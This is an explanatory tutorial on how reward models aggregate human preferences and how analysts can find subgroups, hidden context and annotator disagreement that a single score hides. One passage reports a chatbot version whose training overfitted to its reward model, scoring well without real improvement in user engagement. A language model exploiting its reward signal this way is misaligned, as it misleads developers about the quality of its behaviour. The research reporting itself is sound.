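# Finding subgroups where a reward model's preferences differ from the aggregate

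## What a reward model learns and what counts as a divergent subgroup

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who cannot grade every response that training produces. The model learns from choices that many people made between responses to many kinds of prompts. Its scores across the whole dataset give an aggregate ranking of kinds of responses, which can be wrong for parts of the data. For example, a model that mostly scores long answers above short ones may do the opposite on coding questions. People in one country may also want the opposite of what the pooled choices suggest.

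A subgroup here is any part of the data that meets a stated condition, such as "prompts about medication" or "annotators over 60". A divergence is a difference between the ranking in a subgroup and the aggregate ranking. A divergence is a reversal if the majority preference between two responses in the subgroup is the opposite of the majority preference in the aggregate.

### From people's choices to a score

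Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the outline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between its responses, train a reward model on those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

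To provide preference data, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, ideally from a recent version of the language model in training, and marks the better one. The form may offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss. The literature calls the winner the chosen response, but Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong.

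Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a current source. The annotator chose the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more hedged, and the label does not record which of those qualities led to the choice.

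*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The remaining disagreement presumably reflects both carelessness and real differences in what people want, which pooled labels do not separate. Of the prompts, 45.6% asked for generated text and only 1.9% for extraction of information. If preferences on the extraction prompts had been the reverse of those on all the others, the totals would hardly have changed.

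To turn wins and losses into scores, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

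Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

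Under this formula, if a share $q$ of annotators choose $y_1$ over $y_2$, the average loss at a score gap $d$ is $-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$. This is smallest where $\sigma(d) = q$, or $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.7$, the gap is about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator has a 70% chance of choosing $y_1$ or 70% of annotators always choose it and 30% never do.

The other consequence is that raw scores are not comparable across prompts. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for another, does not change the fit. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first response is better. Across prompts, one can compare only the order of the responses within each prompt or the gaps between their scores.

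Developers then use the scores to train the language model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe two ways of doing so for Meta's social chatbots. In rejection sampling, the developers generate several candidate responses per prompt, keep the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold, and fine-tune the language model on what they kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective for the language model $\pi$ is

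$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\tau$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that score well without being any better. (A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model, though Liu and colleagues note that it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.)

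Averaging across all prompts would have obscured a problem with the twelfth version of Meta's model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored this version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the breadth of users' engagement rose by only 0.05% and its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

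### Rankings, distances and consensus

Comparing rankings across prompts requires the same items on every prompt. Response types provide them: for each prompt, someone produces, say, a detailed answer, a concise answer and a refusal, and the reward model scores all three. (Public leaderboards also use Bradley–Terry scores, but there the items are whole language models.)

A ranking is an order of the items from best to worst. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite order. For three items it runs from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 3, when one is the other backwards. The consensus ranking of a set of rankings is the one with the smallest total distance to all of them, a rule that Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, traces to Kemeny in 1959. Here is an invented set of ten prompts:

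| Prompts | Ranking by score | Distance from "detailed, concise, refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | detailed, concise, refusal | 0 |
| 3 | concise, detailed, refusal | 1 |
| 1 | refusal, concise, detailed | 3 |

The order "detailed, concise, refusal" has a total distance of 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The next-best order, "concise, detailed, refusal", has a total distance of 8, so the first order is the consensus. It agrees with the majority on every pair, because detailed beats concise on six prompts to four, and each beats refusal on nine to one. The last prompt, which might be a request for something dangerous, has exactly the reverse order.

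Majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of people rank detailed over concise over refusal, a third concise over refusal over detailed, and a third refusal over detailed over concise, then detailed beats concise, concise beats refusal, and refusal beats detailed, each by two to one. A consensus ranking still exists, though here three orders tie for it. Scores cannot reproduce the cycle, because numbers always fall into one order. Fang and colleagues list this among the main limits of the Bradley–Terry model.

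Finding a consensus ranking is NP-hard in general, and Peters proved that it stays NP-hard with only three input rankings. The difficulty comes from long lists. Three response types have only 6 possible orders and six have 720, so a computer can try them all. A more practical weakness of the Kendall distance is that it counts a swap between two nearly equal scores as much as a swap between scores far apart.

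### Divergent from what?

"The reward model diverges on this subgroup" can mean three different things, and switching between them causes much confusion. The model's ranking in the subgroup may differ from its own aggregate ranking, from the majority preference of all annotators over all the data, or from the subgroup's preference. The subgroup's preference may be the choices annotators made on those particular prompts or the choices of that particular group of annotators.

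Suppose that annotators compare a detailed and a concise answer on 1,000 prompts. In 100 of the prompts the user mentions being in a hurry. The annotators choose the detailed answer on 70% of the ordinary prompts but on only 20% of the hurried ones, which makes 650 choices out of 1,000 for detail overall. Reward model A scores the detailed answer higher on ordinary prompts and the concise one higher on hurried prompts. Reward model B scores the detailed answer higher everywhere. On the hurried prompts the comparisons come out like this:

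| Compared with | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own aggregate ranking | reversed | same |
| the population's preference | reversed | same |
| the people's choices on hurried prompts | same | reversed |

Model A has learned to score concise answers higher when the prompt is hurried, while Model B contradicts the annotators on 80 of the 100 hurried prompts. A search that compares each model only with its own aggregate would still flag A but not B. Suppose A also scored concise answers higher on Spanish prompts, where annotators still wanted detail. This reversal would be a mistake, but compared with A's aggregate it would look just like the one on hurried prompts. We could tell them apart only by checking which answers people chose on the Spanish prompts.

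Comparing a model with itself is still the natural place to start, because it requires only prompts, generated responses and scores, with no new human labels. But a divergence found this way needs to be checked against people's choices, and finding none is only weak evidence that none exists, since a model may receive the relevant information and make little use of it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced datasets in which the preferred response to a prompt reverses when the stated context changes. Existing models did better with the context than without it, but they could fail to give it full weight, and fine-tuning a model to use context helped considerably.

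*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a more drastic test. A language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and a reward model scored them before and after the input was altered in several ways. Of these changes, deleting the question disturbed the ranking of the solutions least. The result may not carry over to ordinary chat, because the test used one small reward model built to score mathematical reasoning, and a written solution often reveals what the problem was. But it does show that a prompt can be in the input and have little effect on the ranking.

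### Prompts, response pairs and annotators

A subgroup can be defined by features of the prompt (its topic, its language, whether the user asks for brevity), the pair of responses (one is much longer, one refuses, both are correct) or the annotator (age, country, profession, or which person it was). A reward model does not receive all of this information.

The reward model receives the prompt, which in Meta's system consists of the system prompt, the instructions for the character that the chatbot plays, and the conversation so far. The ranking can therefore change with the kind of prompt, and every comparison in the table above makes sense.

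A reward model's design determines whether its judgment of a response can depend on the response it is compared with. The common pointwise model scores one response at a time, so an answer gets the same score whatever the alternative. It can favour long answers, because length is a property of a single answer, but it cannot lower a plain answer's score only when the alternative is wittier. A pairwise model can do this because it takes both responses as input. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds, used the pointwise scores for reinforcement learning, and calculated win rates with both to guard against overfitting.

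A reward model's input normally doesn't identify the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give annotator identity as an example of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a preference label but is not given to the reward model. Without that information, the model gives the same prompt and response the same score whoever the annotator is. Comparing its scores across groups of annotators is therefore pointless, because any difference must come from the groups having judged different prompts or responses. An analyst can instead test whether the scores fit some groups' choices worse than others'.

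However, users sometimes state their age or job in the prompt, and personalised reward models also take in information about the person. Liu and colleagues describe several such models. One way to provide this information is to show the model some of the user's earlier choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a test of whether such a model uses those choices. The researchers reverse the preferences in the earlier examples without changing any of the text, keep only the cases where the right answer must also reverse, and count how often the model's prediction reverses.

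When the subgroups are groups of annotators, researchers must also first decide whose preferences the model should represent, which they cannot determine from the data. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be the average person's preference, a subgroup's, each individual's, or some robust compromise. A model that scores by the majority view works as intended if the target is the average, but fails a minority if the target is each group's own preference.

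### The order of work

It makes sense to test for disagreement before searching for its source, because if preferences within the data differ no more than chance would produce, any subgroup the search finds is likely to be noise. If they differ more than that, the analyst prepares the data by choosing the response types and recording the features of each prompt, pair or annotator that may define a subgroup. The analyst can then search with a decision tree, which splits the data step by step to reduce impurity, a measure of how much the rankings within one part disagree with each other. Other methods look directly for the subgroups that deviate most. Because a search tries so many conditions, some will look striking by chance, so the analyst has to validate each candidate on data the search did not use. The analyst then looks for an explanation, since the same divergence may reflect a legitimate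 need, a quirk of the responses or a gap in the training data. Depending on the cause, the right response may be to leave the model alone, collect more labels, retrain the model or give it information it lacked.

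## Testing whether one reward score hides disagreement

A reward model gives a response a single score whether annotators agreed about it or were sharply divided. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs more information, such as several people's answers to the same question or a model that also predicts how much people's judgements vary. Both can reveal disagreement, but people also disagree for reasons unrelated to subgroups.

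### How hidden context enters the score

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as information that affects a preference label but is not available to the reward model, and they list four sources of it. Annotators have different preferences. A dataset may mix labelling objectives, with some annotators choosing the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Annotators may respond to circumstances that the model does not observe, such as the day of the week. People are also noisy and inconsistent, which the framework treats as another hidden variable. Because the definition includes noise, practically every preference dataset has hidden context, and detecting it does not by itself show that people want different things.

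Response $a$ has value $u(a,z)$ to a person in hidden context $z$. The person chooses $a$ over $b$ if $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$, and chooses at random if the values are equal. The reward model never receives $z$, so it can learn only from $p(a,b)$, the overall share of choices between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training turns these shares into an order by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against a response drawn at random from the set $A$ of all responses:

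$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b),$$

where a response counts as winning half the time against itself. The proof rests on a condition that the best-fitting scores must meet. For every response $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the sum of $a$'s predicted win rates under the scores, and the right side is the sum of its observed win rates in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted sum, so the response with the higher observed sum must get the higher score.

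Their motivating example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and do not want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and 20% low incomes, and that three possible responses have these invented values:

| Response | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
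|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.77 |
| General encouragement | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| Grant information | 1 | 30 | 6.8 | 0.30 |

Grant information wins only 20% of its comparisons with either alternative, so its Borda count is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.30. The reward model ranks it last, although it has the highest average value (expected utility). Low-income students would rank it first. Their ranking has a Kendall distance of 2 from the aggregate because it reverses both pairs that include the grant.

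A response's Borda count equals the average of its percentile in each person's ranking, so it ignores how strongly people feel. Low-income students rank the grant information first whether its value to them is 6 or 30. Ignoring strength of feeling can be a fault, but it can also be a protection, since a ranking by average value would let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

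The Borda count can also disagree with the majority. In another of the proofs, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and B beats C by 90% to 10%. A also has the highest average value, but its Borda count is 0.57 and B's is 0.60, so the reward model ranks B first. A reward model's ranking of a pair can therefore contradict the pooled majority even when training worked as designed.

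The order does match average value if hidden context makes each response's value vary around its own average independently of the others and with the same distribution, as random errors of judgement would. The grant example breaks this condition because the value of the grant information varies enormously between students, while the other two responses have the same value for every student.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each response any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Real datasets include some pairs more often than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If annotators had compared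 A with B far more often than they compared either with C, the scores would have to fit A's 60% share against B, and A would come first. The same opinions can therefore produce different aggregate rankings depending on which comparisons developers collect.

### What choices alone leave open

Even a better training method could not, in general, recover average value from the same comparisons. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. Response B may be worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half, averaging 1, or it may be worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, averaging −1. In both cases B wins half of its comparisons with A, so no method can tell from the choices which response is better on average.

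The missing information is the strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recovering it from how long people take to choose. The paper uses a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, so a strong preference leads to a quick choice. Under this model, the average preference can be estimated even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. The paper tests the method on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards. The usual datasets for language models do not record response times, and even if they did, an analyst would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading two long answers.

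Anonymous choices also leave open whether a divided vote comes from wavering annotators or from fixed camps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that some annotators may have no preference but have to pick a side because the form offers no other option. An even split can have three quite different explanations, and two changes to data collection tell them apart:

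| What lies behind a 50/50 split | Same person answers twice | Form offers "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides at random | answers differ half the time | nobody uses it |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | answers never differ | nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | answers differ half the time | everyone uses it |

In all three cases, two different annotators disagree half the time. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance between people in their average answer, counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. They prove that

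$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different annotators disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one annotator gives two different answers. For the population with two fixed camps, $\tau = 2(0.5 - 0) = 1$. For the other two it is 0. The formula requires the repeated answers to be independent apart from the person's underlying preference, so an annotator who remembers the first answer and copies it would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

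Under a worst-case bound, estimating $\tau$ for one pair of responses to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 880 repeated pairs of answers and 3,500 ordinary labels. Simulations needed far fewer to separate clear-cut cases, but most preference datasets have only a handful of labels per pair, so an analyst would have to pool many pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so removing a few careless annotators would not solve the problem.

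### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a detector of hidden context, needs only ordinary comparisons. For each prompt and response, the reward model returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in place of a single score. These describe a bell curve of the values that the response has across hidden contexts. To predict a choice between $a$ and $b$, the method treats their values as independent draws from the two curves. The difference between the draws has mean $\mu(a) - \mu(b)$ and variance $\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2$, so the probability that $a$ wins is

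$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If annotators chose $a$, the loss is $-\log P(a \succ b)$.

Suppose the means are 1 and 0. If both standard deviations are 1, the model gives $a$ a 76% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.27 if $a$ wins and 1.43 if it loses. If both are 3, the chance is 59%, and the losses are 0.52 and 0.90. When $a$ wins 60% of the time, the larger standard deviations give a lower average loss, 0.67 against 0.74. But moving the means closer together would fit that one pair equally well. A response's spread can be detected only by comparing it with many others, because a divisive response surprisingly often loses to poor responses and beats good ones.

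A second version, the categorical model, replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. Either version yields a summary for the whole dataset, the explained-variance figure

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

$r^2$ is 1 if the prompt and response determine the value completely, and it falls as hidden context accounts for more of the variation. It also depends on how much the responses in the dataset vary in quality. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average spread $\sigma^2$ is 1, then $r^2$ is 0.8. If the dataset contained only responses of similar quality, with a variance of 1 between the means, the same disagreement would give 0.5. The $r^2$ values of two datasets are therefore comparable only if their responses vary in quality to a similar degree.

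Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which annotators chose either the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. At first, the mixed objectives were not really hidden. The harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could tell from the prompt which objective applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotator, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. They then trained models based on Llama-2-7B and obtained these values of $r^2$:

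| Training labels | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the objectives lowered $r^2$ in both versions, as it should. However, a single objective gave 0.53 in one version and mixed objectives gave 0.53 in the other, so no fixed value can indicate hidden context. An analyst needs a comparison dataset and has to use the same version of the method on both datasets. The planted conflict was also large, affecting half of the data, and real differences between people may be much subtler.

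The predicted spread was wider for responses where the objectives conflicted. The researchers tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. The categorical model preferred the harmful reply in 32.1% of pairs when replies were ranked by mean value, but in only 13.4% when they were ranked by the first percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises replies with a wide spread. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% under both rankings.

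### What annotators disagree about

On HH-RLHF, the detector was tested against a conflict that the researchers had created. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement that arises on its own, using two datasets with several judgements per pair, and released the individual labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. They rated each response from 1 to 5, so the difference between a person's two ratings gives their preference.

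They counted preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The share of pairs with disagreement depends on the rule used to define it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found opposing judgements of overall quality on 45.6% of MultiPref examples, but annotators agreed completely about harmlessness on 87.1%.

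To find out why preferences diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
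| Response style | Aesthetic taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity, or how much the answer assumes the user knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

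A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Three authors also independently labelled 50 new examples from each dataset and reached moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preference and not annotator error, because factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the cases. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses and had no repeated judgments from the same person. An annotator who picked the shorter of two responses may consistently prefer brevity or may have been tired. The taxonomy is still useful for a subgroup search, since an analyst can measure several of its categories, including differences in length, format and refusal, and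 use them as descriptors.

### How well models detect divided pairs

In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every annotator's label should predict about 50% for an evenly divided pair. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did not learn to recognise such pairs. They trained one model on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2 ratings directly. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. On strongly divided pairs the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. A language model trained on such scores would learn one side's preference almost as strongly as if all annotators shared it.

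They then tested whether a reward model could identify the strongly divided pairs in 500 held-out examples from each dataset. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the detector ranks a divided pair above an undivided one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For ordinary reward models, they used a small score gap as the sign of division.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
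|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Distributional preference learning, mean and variance | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rating classifier | not applicable | 0.648 |

The distributional method did only a little better than guessing. It was also worse at predicting which response people preferred, with an accuracy of 53.3% on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for the Bradley–Terry model with majority labels. This is a reason not to trust the predicted spread of any single response. It doesn't overturn the HH-RLHF result, because detecting that a whole dataset mixes two objectives is easier than identifying individual pairs that people disagree on.

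The improved mean-and-variance model trains on the full distribution of labels for a pair, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. It also drops the assumption that the values of the two responses are independent, since people who like one response tend to like a similar one. The rating classifier predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. It would still rank an undivided pair as more divisive than a divided one about 35% of the time.

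A weak classifier can still help an analyst decide which prompts to read. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and read the 50 ranked most divisive. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and eight were underspecified. They did not read the rest of the benchmark for comparison, so it is unclear how much more common such cases were in the top 50.

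Wang and colleagues object to the mean-and-variance model for a different reason. Its bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent two camps. If half of annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the curve centres on 3, a rating that nobody gave. The categorical version avoids this problem because it can have several peaks. Wang and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples, to draw many possible rewards for each response without assuming a shape for the distribution. They compared its output with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. The samples formed separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point, so separate clusters suggest real division but fall far short of proving it.

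*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a reward model unrelated to the dataset of that name, is designed to separate real differences in preference from uncertainty. It combines several bell curves, with means intended to represent conflicting preferences and widths intended to represent uncertainty. When the model was trained on data in which the preferred response changes with the stated context, some of its components came to rank responses in opposite ways. However, the researchers simulated inconsistent annotators from existing datasets and did not test whether the components matched real groups of people. Anonymous choices on a single pair are not enough to distinguish persistent disagreement from noise, so any such distinction must rest on patterns across pairs and on the model's assumptions.

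The difficulty also arises with graded ratings. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models trained to predict how much people's ratings vary gave higher predictions for more divided items. But the predictions clustered in the middle of the range and barely distinguished moderate from high disagreement. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than models that predicted the variance directly.

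### From detecting disagreement to locating it

These tests can show that a dataset contains more disagreement than its prompts and responses explain, and they can point, imperfectly, to the items where it is concentrated. They do not identify who disagrees or under what condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues could attribute the fall in $r^2$ to mixed objectives because they had mixed the objectives themselves. Two groups of annotators who wanted different things from the same replies could have lowered $r^2$ just as much. To distinguish these causes, an analyst would need a record of which objective or annotator produced each label, and would then have to check whether preferences differ by objective or by annotator.

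A high $r^2$ does not rule out subgroups either. If all annotators in the earlier example had agreed that hurried users need concise answers, no context would be hidden, because the prompt shows that the user is hurried. A reward model could then predict every choice with little spread, yet its ranking would still reverse on the hurried prompts. The original HH-RLHF labels were similar, in that the prompt revealed the objective. Little hidden context therefore suggests that a search for subgroups among annotators won't find much, but it is almost no evidence about differences between kinds of prompt. Finding those requires comparing how the same response types rank across prompts.

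## Choosing the responses to rank and the features that describe each input

Methods for ranking data require every row to rank the same items. Dery (2021), in *Multi-label Ranking*, defines the basic task of label ranking as ordering one fixed set of labels for each instance. Preference data does not have this form, because each prompt has its own responses. If one prompt's responses explain vaccines and another's give recipes for lentil soup, the two rankings have no items in common, so the Kendall distance between them is undefined. An analyst can produce the same response types for every prompt, or treat the language models that wrote the responses as the items. Another option is to keep the original pairs and describe each one by the difference between its two responses.

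### Writing the same response types for every prompt

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, built mostly with GPT-4o. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a detailed answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, then removed the formatting, and finally summarised the plain text into a concise answer. The researchers did this for one good and one bad answer, so every prompt has six responses for a reward model to rank. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same three styles on five kinds of prompt: chat, code, maths, requests that a model should refuse, and requests that only sound dangerous.

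Generating the text is cheap. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Checking the text takes more work. For RM-Bench's chat prompts, annotators checked that the good answer was correct and that the bad one contained a planted error, and the researchers dropped any prompt that failed. Fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts remained. The set probably lacks prompts for which a convincing error is hard to write, along with any subgroup made up of them.

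A response type can also mean different things on different prompts. These are the average lengths of the good answers in RM-Bench, in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Domain | Concise | Detailed, with Markdown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 25 | 385 | 15.4 |
| Chat | 40 | 423 | 10.6 |
| Maths | 319 | 720 | 2.3 |
| Code | 503 | 664 | 1.3 |

A reward model might favour the detailed answer in chat but not in code only because the two code answers are nearly the same length. The analyst should therefore record each response's length as well as its type.

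Rewriting also changes more than the analyst asks for. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the vowel opening, but it also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, as if opening vowels lowered the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. RATE therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, since neither has typos. The method assumes that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the attribute under study.

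Rankings of response types can have the same bias. In RM-Bench, the formatted answer is an original, the plain one is a rewrite, and the concise one is a rewrite of a rewrite, so the styles also differ in how many times GPT-4o has rewritten them. Rewriting every type the same number of times would be safer. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses a separate variable for changes that different kinds of rewrite share.

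People can rank response types as well. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose between these responses and a default one from a Llama model. Curating responses by hand kept the set small. Each prompt covered only one of four value dimensions, so only prompts that share a dimension have the same set of response types to rank.

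### Using language models as the items

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), every language model in a chosen set answers every prompt, and several reward models score all the answers. This gives a complete table without any rewriting, but requires one generation per model per prompt.

Votes are already available from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two language models' answers to their own prompts. Each vote compares only two models, so ranking all the models for one kind of prompt takes many votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable ranking for SQL, a database language, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of prompts are about SQL, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total to get that many. They instead trained a language model on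 up to 1.5 million votes to read a prompt and return a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 language models. This gives a full ranking for every prompt, but the rankings are predictions, so a subgroup search on them can find only differences that the predictor has learned.

The larger problem with ranking models is that a difference between subgroups can have more than one explanation. If model X ranks above model Y everywhere except on French prompts, people may want something different in French, or X may write bad French. Ranking response types makes this less ambiguous because each type is defined by a known property.

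Near-copies distort the results further. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that when Arena voters compare versions of one model, the log-odds of a win are 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry scores imply, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Related models also word their answers alike. In a Kendall distance, near-copies reduce the weight of other comparisons. If four of six items are versions of one model, swapping the other two changes only 1 of 15 pairs, compared with 1 of 3 if that model had a single version.

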